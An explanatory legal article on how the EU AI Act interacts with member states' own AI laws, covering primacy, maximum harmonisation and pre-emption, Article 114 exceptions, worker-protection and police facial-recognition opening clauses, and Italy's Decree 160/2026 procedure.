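# National AI Laws Under the EU AI Act and the Risk of Divergent Obligations

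## How the AI Act and national AI laws fit together

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers companies and public bodies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. Its drafters wanted one set of rules for all 27 member states because, as the Commission explains in its FAQ, separate national responses to AI could fragment the internal market, the area in which goods and services move freely between member states.

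Member states nevertheless pass their own AI laws. Some do little more than name a regulator and set fines. Others place duties on doctors or employers, create crimes, or change who must prove what when someone sues over harm from an AI system. Italy now has a framework of this second kind, made up of Law 132/2025, Decree 160/2026 and Decree 179/2026. A company that offers one AI system across the EU may therefore face a divergent obligation, meaning a duty or legal consequence that attaches to the system in one member state but not in another. The connection between EU and national law determines how far EU law permits such divergence and whether it makes AI safer or less safe.

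### Regulations, directives and primacy

The EU legislates mainly through regulations and directives. Under Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, a regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A directive requires each state to achieve a result but lets national authorities choose the form and methods.

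The AI Act is a regulation, so it needs no national statute to take effect. EUR-Lex's *European Union regulations* notes that individuals can invoke a regulation directly before national courts. With a directive, each national parliament must first pass its own law, generally within two years, in a step called transposition. If a state misses the deadline, a citizen can sometimes rely on the directive against that state but, according to EUR-Lex's *European Union directives*, never against another private person. Firms in Lisbon and Helsinki therefore read the same text of the AI Act, whereas a directive would normally have produced 27 national versions.

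If a national law contradicts an EU rule, the EU rule prevails. This principle, called primacy, goes back to a 1964 ruling by the European Court of Justice. *Costa v Enel judgment* (Mańko, 2024) recounts how the Milan advocate Flaminio Costa refused to pay an electricity bill from Enel, the company Italy had created by nationalising its power industry. The Italian government argued that a later Italian statute prevailed over the earlier European treaty. The Court rejected that view, reasoning that European law would no longer be uniform across the member states if any of them could escape a treaty rule by passing a domestic law.

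The precedence of EU law applies to every kind of national act, from a statute to a ministerial circular. The treaties do not contain this principle, but EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law* cites a declaration annexed to them that refers to the Court of Justice's case law. National judges mostly enforce the principle, by refusing to apply national provisions that conflict with EU law.

Primacy has two limits that matter for AI laws. The Court confined it to rules with direct effect, meaning rules that a court can apply as they stand, and most of the treaty rules in Costa's case failed that test. Primacy also applies only when national and EU law conflict. If a national law adds something the EU text does not address, there may be no conflict, and the dispute is then about pre-emption, the loss of a member state's power to legislate on a matter because EU law already governs it.

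### What the AI Act regulates

Most duties in the Act fall on either providers or deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A firm that sells software for screening CVs is a provider, and a bank that uses it to screen applicants is a deployer.

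The Act grades duties for AI systems by risk and bans the riskiest practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and real-time facial recognition and similar biometric identification by police in public places. The EU added the ninth in 2026, and it covers AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

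Below the bans come high-risk systems. A system can enter this class by two routes:

- It is a safety component of a product that EU product law already regulates, or is itself such a product, and that product law requires an outside body to check it. AI-based medical software is the usual example. Annex I of the Act lists the product laws.
- Its provider intends it for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as marking exams, filtering job applications, scoring creditworthiness or assessing evidence for the police.

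Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Before sale, they must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements, and afterwards they must report serious incidents. Deployers have lighter duties, which include following the instructions for use, assigning a competent person to oversee the system, and monitoring how it runs. Employers must tell staff before using a high-risk system at work, and public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using one.

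Transparency duties apply to some systems, whether or not they are high-risk, so that people can tell when they are dealing with a chatbot or watching a deepfake. Most other AI systems carry few or no duties under the Act.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate chapter in the Act because they can do a wide range of tasks and so have no single intended use to grade. Their providers must document the model, pass information to the companies that build on it, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk have stricter duties, including assessing and reducing that risk. The European Commission's examples of systemic risk include help with chemical or biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and escape from human control. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used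 more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, or exempt a model above it if the provider shows that it is not among the most advanced. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, usually count as models with systemic risk.

Some AI lies outside the Act altogether, including systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For these the Act harmonises nothing.

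### Who enforces it

The Commission and the member states divide supervision between them. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

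By default, national market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems. They can investigate operators and order a system off the market. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, moved part of this work to the EU level. Its official text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the AI Office the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts, police, border agencies and financial institutions.

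When a developer builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office supervises the developer. A law firm that uses the chatbot remains under its national authority, because the AI Office can supervise a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or part of the same group. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on the developer's model is also under national supervision. If a national authority suspects a breach that falls within the AI Office's competence, it can ask the Office to act. The Office must answer within four months and may decline if it gives reasons.

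### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

EU laws often enter into force long before anyone has to obey them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a guide from a law blog, therefore uses the word "applicable" instead, meaning that a regulator can enforce the duty. The duties of general-purpose model providers do not fit this definition neatly. They began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine providers began a year later, according to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

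| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; rules on national authorities and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement against providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
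| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Without the Omnibus, the duties for Annex III uses would have applied from 2 August 2026. They were delayed partly because technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Another reason, according to the Omnibus's recitals (the numbered reasons that precede its articles), was that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Missing national laws therefore helped to postpone the central part of a directly applicable regulation in every member state, including those that had acted on time.

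A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and its provider can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2028 that has never met the high-risk requirements. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply to it, but until its design changes significantly, any rules written specifically for AI in hiring may well be national ones.

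### Why a regulation still needs national laws

The AI Act applies directly, so its duties bind companies without national legislation. For most AI systems, however, the Act relies on the member states to provide inspectors, budgets and court procedures. Other national provisions go beyond these arrangements. They fall into three kinds, and one statute can contain all three, so each provision has to be classified separately.

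The AI Act requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that carry out outside conformity assessments. Under the European Commission's *Article 70*, these authorities must be independent and adequately funded, with permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. One authority must serve as the single point of contact. In Germany, that office is the sole channel to the Commission and to its counterparts in other states, according to *Single Point of Contact* from the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. Beyond these requirements, governments can decide for themselves, and a recital of the Act allows them to appoint any kind of public entity.

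States must also set penalties. Article 99, reproduced as amended in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, sets the maximum fines for large companies: €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for breaches of a list of other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities, with the higher figure applying in each case. National law settles the rest, including who imposes the fine, which is a regulator in some countries and a court in others. For duties not on the list, such as supporting AI literacy among staff, the Act sets no maximum and requires only that penalties be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. By 2 August 2027 every state must also have a regulatory sandbox in operation, alone or with other states, where companies can test new AI systems under supervision. A national law that does what the Act requires of member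 states is an implementing law.

An opening clause expressly lets member states add to the Act or depart from it. The ban on real-time biometric identification by police contains one. A state may pass a law allowing the practice to search for missing people or victims of abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack, or to pursue 16 kinds of serious crime, subject to prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. Without such a law, the ban applies in full. The Omnibus added another opening clause, Article 60a, which lets states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in products such as cars, aircraft and machinery. To do so, a state must adopt a framework with safeguards and notify the Commission before using it.

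**Provisions the Act does not mention.** No article of the AI Act makes it a crime to spread a deepfake, specifies what doctors must tell patients about AI, or settles who bears the burden of proof in a claim for damages. National laws on these matters can create an additional duty or attach a new consequence to conduct that the Act already regulates. Their legal position is the least certain of the three, because the Act's silence may mean that the EU left the matter to member states or that it decided against any further rule.

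The Omnibus resolves this in only one area. According to its recitals, the new ban on systems that make intimate images without consent does not stop prosecutors from using national criminal law, provided that nobody is punished twice for the same conduct, and victims keep their national remedies for violations of privacy, dignity and image rights. But the recitals concern that ban and the related ban on child abuse material, and do not give states general permission to attach criminal or civil liability to other AI systems.

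### Three kinds of divergence

National provisions can make the law on the same AI system differ between member states in three ways.

- **Divergence of duties:** what people must or must not do differs. Police may scan a crowd with live facial recognition in a state that has used the opening clause, and may not in a state that has not.
- **Divergence of sanctions:** the duty is the same, but the consequence of breaking it differs. A town council that breaches the Act may face a fine in one state and none in another, since Article 99 lets each state decide how far its public bodies can be fined.
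- **Divergence of enforcement practice:** duty and sanction match on paper, but authorities apply them differently or not at all. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute rated the choice of authorities as clear in nine member states, while Austria had yet to appoint a market surveillance authority.

Opening clauses and additional duties mostly cause duties to differ between member states. Implementing laws cause sanctions and enforcement practice to differ, and some of this variation is unavoidable because the Act leaves the choice of regulator and much of the penalty scale to the states. A company's lawyers can find differences in duties or sanctions by comparing statutes. Differences in enforcement practice are harder to detect, since two countries with identical texts may have very different numbers of inspectors.

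## Maximum harmonisation and what member states may not add

Whether a member state may add its own duty depends on how much of the subject the AI Act already covers. EU lawyers describe this coverage with the terms minimum, maximum and partial harmonisation. For example, an EU law might cap lawnmower noise at 90 decibels. Under minimum harmonisation, the law sets only a minimum level of protection, so a state may lower the limit to 80. Under maximum harmonisation, it also sets the maximum level of protection, so every state must let a 90-decibel mower onto its market. Under partial harmonisation, the law covers only some aspects of the subject, such as noise, and leaves others, such as exhaust fumes, to the states. A law can be both partial and maximum, in which case no state may tighten the noise limit but each may set its own limit for fumes.

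A state that demanded extra technical documentation from providers of high-risk systems would almost certainly lose in court, because the AI Act already sets out that duty in detail. It is much less clear whether the Act also prevents states from regulating systems and uses on which it imposes no obligations.

### Article 114 and the power to harmonise

The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it power, and no treaty article mentions AI. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows the EU to align national laws so that the internal market can function. A second basis, Article 16 on personal data, supports only a few rules on police use of AI. *The Role of Article 114 TFEU* (Marusvić, 2025) describes Article 114 as a functional power, meaning that it is limited by a goal rather than a list of subjects. The EU can therefore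 use it for almost anything linked to the market.

The Court of Justice requires a measure under Article 114 to actually remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. In *Tobacco Advertising* (2000), it accepted that the EU may also act against future obstacles if they are likely and the measure aims to prevent them. In a 2015 case that Inuit groups brought over a ban on seal products, the Court added that the EU need not name the states whose laws cause the problem.

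Recital 3 of the AI Act follows this case law closely. It records that certain member states have "already explored" national AI rules, which makes the fragmentation the Commission feared look likely. Preventing national AI laws was therefore part of the legal justification for the Act. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, names this as one of the Act's two main motives, the other being gaps in the existing protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

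Article 114 also rules out treating the whole Act as a minimum standard to which national parliaments may add. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) cites the 2016 *Philip Morris* case, in which tobacco companies challenged an EU directive on cigarettes. The Court reasoned that a directive under Article 114 would be unlawful if it harmonised a matter and still let states add rules on it. The Court upheld the cigarette directive because it found that the directive harmonised only certain aspects of packaging and labelling, which left states free to require plain packs. A government defending a national AI law must therefore show either that the Act does not cover the matter or that an article of the Act expressly permits the national rule.

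### The pre-emption argument

According to Recital 1, the Act ensures the free movement of AI-based goods and services and so stops member states from "imposing restrictions on the development, marketing and use" of such systems, except where the Act expressly allows them. Taken at face value, this wording supports a far-reaching argument:

1. Where EU rules deal with a matter exhaustively, member states may not impose stricter rules on the same matter.
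2. The matter that the AI Act deals with is the development, marketing and use of all AI systems.
3. The Act places few or no duties on most AI systems.
4. Member states therefore may not regulate those systems either.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius made an early form of this argument about the Commission's 2021 draft. The draft's duties fell mainly on high-risk systems, but its stated scope covered all AI systems, under a definition broad enough to capture features of most software. They found this unusual because ordinary EU product laws, which follow a template called the New Legislative Framework, do not typically harmonise areas in which they impose no requirements. The draft seemed to do so, and it risked creating what they called a cliff edge, with detailed rules for high-risk systems, practically none for the rest, and no power for member states to fill the gap. They concluded that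 the Act might do more to deregulate AI than to regulate it.

*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, applies the point to the Act as adopted. It calls the Act a "constitutional oddity" because it occupies virtually the whole policy space of AI systems but places substantive duties on only a fraction of them. On this account, the Act displaces far more national law than it replaces with duties of its own. The article argues that public debate dwells on the detailed requirements and so misses the Act's main purpose, which is to keep the market from fragmenting. It does not object to harmonisation as such.

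Two steps of the argument need little defence. First, exhaustive EU rules exclude stricter national ones because of primacy and the treaty rule that, where the EU and the states share a power, states may legislate only as far as the EU has not. Second, according to the Commission, the Act places few duties on most systems. In the European Commission's *Parliamentary question*, a written answer to the European Parliament, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen stated that the vast majority of AI systems are not subject to the Act's main obligations.

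"Few" is more accurate than "none", because the bans in Article 5 apply to systems of any risk class, and every provider and deployer must take measures to support AI literacy among its staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, reduced this second duty from an obligation to ensure literacy.

It is unsettled whether the AI Act's harmonisation covers every AI system and every use of one. A recital gives the clearest support for this broad reading.

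### The weight of a recital

Recitals are not binding. *Mitgliedstaatliche Regelungspflichten und -spielräume im Rahmen des geplanten AI Act* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2024), a paper by the German parliament's research service, sets out the Court of Justice's settled position that nobody may use a recital to depart from the wording of the articles. Recitals are still an integral part of the legislation, and judges must give them particular attention when interpreting it. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst (2026) warn American readers not to equate recitals with the legislative history that US lawyers often dismiss. The Court reads a text in light of its declared purpose, so recitals help settle what the articles mean.

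Recital 1 therefore cannot forbid national restrictions by itself. It can only help interpret an article, and no article of the AI Act contains the same prohibition. Other EU product laws do have such an article. The Medical Devices Regulation, for example, has one barring member states from prohibiting or restricting the sale of compliant devices. In the AI Act, the equivalent sentence appears only in the preamble, and the Omnibus did not move it into the articles.

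The closest provision in the binding text is Article 1, which lists the Act's contents, including harmonised rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. That wording is not limited to high-risk systems, which favours the broad reading. But it does not mention development, a word that the argument takes from Recital 1. This makes it harder to challenge a national rule about how developers work before a system reaches the market, at least where the Act's own duties do not extend to development. They do extend to it for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

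Other recitals favour a narrower reading. Recital 8 refers to rules on the marketing and use of "certain AI systems", and Recital 9 to harmonised rules for high-risk systems. In *Philip Morris*, the Court relied partly on the word "certain" to find partial harmonisation, although the word appeared there in an article rather than a recital. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that the draft AI Act lacked all the features the Court relied on in that case, and Recital 8 is a weak substitute for those features.

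Protocol 25 to the treaties gives national governments a better argument. It provides that when the EU acts in an area of shared power, it displaces national power only over the elements its measure governs, not over the whole area. The question is then whether the AI Act governs a photo-sorting app by imposing no special duties on it. Supporters of broad pre-emption can answer that the EU legislature sorted AI systems by risk and chose to leave the low-risk ones free, which makes that freedom an EU rule. Opponents can reply that the Act does not govern the systems it leaves free of special duties.

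For marketing, the broad reading is stronger. If 26 member states admit an app and one excludes it, that exclusion is the kind of obstacle Article 114 exists to remove, however low the app's risk.

### Whether the Act covers use

Product law usually regulates little of what buyers do with a product. A state must admit a car that meets EU standards, but it still sets its own speed limits. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that, before the AI Act, no law under the New Legislative Framework had placed duties on users after installation or first use. In its guide to product rules, the Commission accepts that national law may govern the operation of a product.

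The AI Act departs from this tradition by giving deployers duties, and the Commission has not been consistent about how far the departure goes. Its fullest statement is the *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog* (2024), written answers to the digital committee of the Bundestag. Asked how Germany should structure its national law, the Commission replied that the Act fully harmonises the requirements for AI systems so that they apply uniformly when systems are placed on the market or put into service. It said that states could not specify these requirements further unless the Act expressly allowed it, but it did not mention the use of AI systems.

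The committee also asked about a national transparency register that would go beyond high-risk systems. The Commission replied that the Act fully harmonises the duties for marketing or using AI systems. It said it did not recommend extra national registration duties, but did not call them unlawful. It was thus applying the pre-emption argument to systems that mostly carry no registration duty under EU law. On the workplace, where the Act expressly permits rules that favour employees, it advised states to focus on how employers use AI and not to set advance requirements for AI systems as products. This advice roughly follows the traditional distinction between selling a product and using it.

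The Act also suggests that its rules on use are not exhaustive. Article 26 leaves in place other duties that national law imposes on deployers of high-risk systems. According to Recital 63, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under national law that is compatible with EU law. Both texts would have little purpose if national law could never restrict the use of AI.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed that the draft protected national duties on users of high-risk systems but had no similar clause covering all AI systems within its scope. Read literally, it would have given states more freedom to burden users of dangerous systems than users of harmless ones, or less reason to fear a legal challenge when they did. This result is easier to explain if the drafters never meant to harmonise all rules on the use of AI, though one can defend it on the ground that harmless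 systems need no rules. The same gap led them to doubt whether France could keep its 2016 and 2017 rules on algorithmic transparency in the public sector. The final Act eases that doubt, because Article 50 preserves national transparency duties for deployers.

*Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025), a paper by the German parliament's research service, concludes that the Act does not regulate AI systems exhaustively, and that the law of each sector decides whether and how AI may be used in medicine, in machinery or for filtering social media. This conclusion gives national legislatures only limited support for adding their own rules, because most of the sector laws the paper goes on to cite are themselves EU laws, such as the Medical Devices Regulation and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act can apply alongside other EU laws and still bar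 member states from adding to it.

Even if the Act does not cover much of how AI systems are used, a national restriction on use must still satisfy the treaty rules on free movement. The Court has treated limits on use as barriers to trade where they leave customers with little interest in buying the product. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite one such case, about an Italian ban on towing trailers behind motorcycles. A state can justify a barrier on public-interest grounds such as road safety, provided that the rule is proportionate. That justification is unavailable where the Act fully pre-empts national law.

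### Laws that are not about AI

Many laws that were not written with AI in mind still limit its use, and Recital 9 of the AI Act allows for them. The Act's duties apply without prejudice to national law that has the effect of limiting the use of certain AI systems, if that law falls outside the Act's scope or pursues legitimate public-interest aims other than the Act's own. Examples include labour law and the protection of minors, "insofar as they are not specific to AI systems" and pursue other legitimate aims. The labour law exemption also reflects a limit in the treaty, since Article 114(2) excludes provisions on the rights and interests of employed persons.

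The recital is unclear about statutes that apply only to AI but pursue a different aim from the Act. They pass its general test, which requires a law to be neutral about technology "or" to have another aim, but they fail the test in its examples, which requires both. A cautious legislature will therefore make sure that its law meets both conditions.

It is difficult to tell which national laws pursue a different aim from the Act, because the Act has so many aims. Recital 1 lists the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Read literally, that list leaves hardly any other public-interest aim. Yet Recital 9 leaves labour law unaffected, even though labour law often protects workers' health. A more workable reading is that the Act aims to protect these interests against the dangers of AI in particular, so a general law that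 protects them against any danger has a different aim. For example, an employer who may not secretly film staff in the changing room may not do so with an AI camera either, and member states can enforce that rule without the EU's permission.

A law can be specific to AI even if its wording is neutral. If a statute on "conversational software" covered only chatbots built on language models, a court would have good reason to treat it as specific to AI. The general sentence in Recital 9 also covers only limits on use, so it is little help to a state that wants to keep a system off its market altogether.

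### The exits in Article 114

Even where the Act covers a matter, Article 114 allows a member state to depart from the common rule in three ways, all subject to the Commission's control.

Article 114(4) lets a state keep a law it already had when the EU acted. The state must justify the law by one of the major needs in Article 36 of the treaty, such as public security or the protection of human health, or by the protection of the environment or the working environment. These grounds are the broadest of the three exceptions, but few states had an AI law to keep when the EU adopted the Act in June 2024, and Italy's framework came later.

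A state that wants to introduce a new law must rely on Article 114(5) and meet all its conditions. It needs new scientific evidence relating to the environment or the working environment, and it must be responding to a problem that is specific to that state and arose after the EU measure. Consumer protection, children's safety and fundamental rights do not qualify as grounds. The requirement for a local problem is just as serious an obstacle, because companies tend to sell the same AI systems, and so cause the same harms, across the EU. A government whose citizens are harmed by manipulative chatbots, for example, can seldom show that the problem is specific to its country.

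Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also mention public health, citing Article 114(8). But that paragraph only requires the Commission to examine whether to propose an EU measure when a state raises a health problem, and does not allow the state to legislate alone.

Article 114(10) allows the EU to include a safeguard clause in a harmonising law, letting states take provisional measures for non-economic reasons, subject to EU control. Under the AI Act's safeguard procedure, a national authority that finds a dangerous system can restrict it or order it off the market, and the European Commission can then review the decision under Article 81. The authority acts against a particular system based on evidence about it, so a parliament cannot use the procedure to set a general rule for all systems of a kind.

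### Four hypothetical laws

Suppose a state bars companies from offering chatbots to children without a licence from a national authority. A national court would very probably have to disregard the licence requirement, because it restricts marketing and applies only to AI. The requirement protects children's safety and rights, which fall within the Act's own aims, and Recital 9 protects national law on minors only insofar as it is not specific to AI. The Act also covers part of the subject already, since it requires that people be able to tell they are talking to a machine, and Article 5 bans systems that exploit a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm. The state could not rely on Article 114(5), because child protection is not among its grounds. It would do better to regulate everyone who offers a given type of content or service to minors, whether a person or a machine provides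 it, although EU law on online platforms might preclude such a rule.

A national duty to report the energy that AI systems consume would not take any product off the market, but the Commission's advice against national registers suggests that it regards information duties as part of the harmonised matter too. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius gave limits on AI's carbon footprint as an example of rules that states would lose the power to impose. EU law already requires providers of general-purpose models to include known or estimated energy consumption in their technical documentation. For other AI systems, the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct on environmental impact, which suggests that the legislature considered the subject and preferred not to create a duty.

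Article 114(5) covers the environment, but the state would need new evidence of a problem specific to it, and AI consumes electricity everywhere. The reporting duty is most likely to be allowed if it does not mention AI and applies to every large data centre, whatever its computers are doing. A tax on the electricity would avoid the question, because Article 114 does not apply to taxation.

A ban on automated welfare decisions is in a much stronger legal position if it applies whatever the technology. For example, a statute could forbid agencies to refuse or cut a benefit until an official has examined the case. This would cover even a simple program that applies fixed rules written by people, which the Act does not count as an AI system. The statute would regulate how public offices treat claimants and leave companies free to sell their software. Data protection law also supports such a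 ban. As the Deutscher Bundestag paper notes, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, in principle, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact. National law can authorise exceptions to that right, but a state with this statute would choose not to.

Under Recital 63, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful. This largely answers an objection a software vendor could raise, that the Act permits systems for assessing benefit claims under strict conditions because it lists them as high-risk. The ban would also be easier to defend as proportionate because an agency could still use AI to sort files or check sums.

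The hardest case is a national ban on AI-written judgments. The statute explicitly restricts the use of AI, and its aims, a fair trial and the rule of law, are among those in Recital 1 of the Act. The Act also lists AI that helps judges interpret facts and law as high-risk. On the broad reading, these features are enough for the Act to rule out the ban.

There are also good arguments that the Act allows a member state to ban judges from using AI to write judgments. Member states organise their own courts, and a state that tells its judges not to use a tool is like any customer that decides not to buy one. The Act obliges nobody to use AI. Its recitals state that the final decision in court must remain a human activity, so the ban extends a principle the EU already accepts. If the Act only partly harmonises the use of AI, the ban is probably valid, as long as it covers only the writing of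 judgments and does not keep legal software from lawyers or the public. The legislature could make the ban more likely to survive a legal challenge by requiring judges to write their reasons without help from any person or program, but this would be difficult for courts that rely on clerks to draft judgments.

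## Where the AI Act lets national law go further

The AI Act specifies how far national law may go on workplace AI and police facial recognition, so governments seldom need to argue about how much it harmonises in these areas. A state may add to workers' protection but not reduce it, whereas it may relax the Act's default ban on live facial recognition by police. The Act leaves national security and defence entirely to the states.

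| Provision | Position under the Act alone | What national law may do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(11), workers | Employers must tell staff before using high-risk systems | Protect workers more |
| Article 5(2) to (5), live identification by police | Ban | Allow it for listed purposes, with safeguards |
| Article 26(10), identification after the event | Permission, with conditions | Restrict it further |
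| Article 2(3), national security and defence | No rules | Anything that other law allows |

Strictly speaking, Article 2(3) limits the Act's scope and is not an opening clause, since it leaves no EU rule for a state to add to or depart from.

### More protection for workers

Article 2(11) lets member states keep or introduce laws that are "more favourable to workers" in protecting their rights when employers use AI. States may also encourage or allow collective agreements that give workers better terms. A parliament can therefore require employers to consult staff where the Act requires only notice, but it cannot excuse them from giving notice.

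Germany's Works Constitution Act has such a rule. A works council, the elected body that represents a firm's employees, normally has to show that it needs an outside expert, but since 2021 it has not had to do so when it must assess the introduction or use of AI. Article 2(11) lets Germany keep this rule.

Recital 9 does not rule this out, although it protects national labour law only insofar as that law is not specific to AI, and the German rule is. Article 2(11) covers laws on employers' use of AI, and a recital cannot override an article. Under an earlier sentence of the recital, which lacks this restriction, the AI Act should not affect national law on working conditions, health and safety at work, or relations between employers and workers. The two sentences are consistent if the restriction applies to general laws that happen to limit AI, while Article 2(11) separately permits AI-specific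 laws that favour workers.

The line between protecting workers and regulating AI systems is harder to draw. Italy's Law 132/2025 already has a disclosure duty for workplaces. A state might go further and require every employer to give staff a list of all the AI tools in the firm, from shift-planning software to the spelling checker. Several features suggest that such a statute would be labour law. The duty falls on the employer, the products stay as they are, and staff learn something they would otherwise not know. The statute would also extend an existing protection to more tools, since the Act already requires such notice for high-risk systems.

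A software vendor could object on two grounds. First, an employer can list the AI inside the software it buys only if the vendor discloses it, so vendors would in practice have to supply information that the Act does not require for low-risk systems. Second, Article 2(11) is about protecting workers' rights, and a notice about a spelling checker does little to protect them.

The objection about vendors is weak because almost any rule on how employers use a tool has some effect on the companies that sell it. If that effect were enough to rule out a national law, Article 2(11) would permit very little. The objection about trivial tools is stronger. A court could accept the duty for software that monitors, assesses or directs staff, but doubt that applying it to a spelling checker protects anyone's rights. A national law that covered only software that monitors, assesses or directs staff would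 face little risk of a successful challenge.

The duty would be much harder to defend legally if the statute required vendors to certify their software before selling it to employers. The statute would then set a condition for marketing a product, which the Commission advised the Bundestag against.

Job applicants are also a difficult case, because Article 2(11) refers to workers and employers, and someone who has only sent in a CV does not yet have an employer. This matters because recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses. A court might read "workers" broadly, since EU equality law already protects people seeking work. If it did not, a national duty to tell applicants that software ranks their CVs would need another basis, such as data protection law or the clause in Article 26 that preserves other national duties of deployers.

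### Live identification by police

Real-time remote biometric identification means capturing people's faces or other bodily features at a distance and matching them against a database without significant delay. Article 5(1)(h) forbids its use for law enforcement in publicly accessible places. Unlike most of the Act's bans, this one covers only use, so a company may offer the same system to police forces throughout the EU, and each national parliament decides whether its police may use it.

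A parliament can authorise the practice only for the purposes listed in the Act: finding missing people and certain victims, averting terrorist attacks or other imminent threats to life, and pursuing 16 kinds of serious crime. Those crimes must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years under national law. Because criminal codes differ, two states that authorise the practice for every listed purpose may still allow it for different offences.

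Article 5(2) to (5) then sets conditions that no state may drop:

- Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, within limits of time, place and persons. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although in urgent cases they may register it later.
- A judicial authority or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency police may start without approval, but they must ask for it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data.
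- Nobody may take a decision that harms a person legally on the basis of the system's output alone.
- Police must report each use to the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority.
- The state must lay down detailed rules in national law and notify them to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them. It may allow all of the listed purposes or only some, and may set stricter conditions.

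Denmark and Ireland have a special position because these police rules rest on Article 16 of the treaty, not Article 114. Under protocols to the treaties, Denmark is not bound by the rules, and Ireland is bound only where it takes part in the EU police and judicial cooperation that the rules relate to.

### Italy's authorisation in Decree 160/2026

Italy used the clause in Decree 160/2026, which took effect on 30 September 2026. The Italian government's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the draft it sent to parliament in June, describes the provision on live identification as an innovation in Italian law. Before the decree took effect, police would have breached Article 5 if they had scanned a railway station for a kidnapped child. The decree made such a search lawful with authorisation, without any change to the AI Act. In countries where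 parliament has passed no such law, the ban still applies, even if a judge is willing to approve the search.

The draft allows preventive use to avert specific and serious threats (a terrorist attack, or a danger to people's lives or safety) and to find missing people or victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. A separate new provision, Article 359-ter of the code of criminal procedure, deals with suspects. According to Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a summary of the published decree, police may check people's identity or locate them if there is sufficient evidence against them for certain offences listed in EU law, and may also look for fugitives in specified cases.

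For preventive use, the draft sets out the following procedure:

1. A provincial police chief, a provincial commander of the Carabinieri or the financial police, or the head of one of certain central services sends a reasoned request to the public prosecutor in the district capital.
2. The judicial authority issues a reasoned order stating the purpose, the area, the people sought and the duration. An order lasts at most 15 days, but the authority can extend it for further periods of the same length.
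3. Police compare faces only with a suitable database, drawn from existing police records or from images they acquired lawfully. They may not use databases built by untargeted scraping.
4. If delay would risk serious and irreparable harm, police may start at once after informing the prosecutor, if necessary by telephone. They must request authorisation within 24 hours, and the authority must decide within another 24.
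5. If police miss a deadline or lack authorisation, they must stop and delete all data and results, which nobody may then use.

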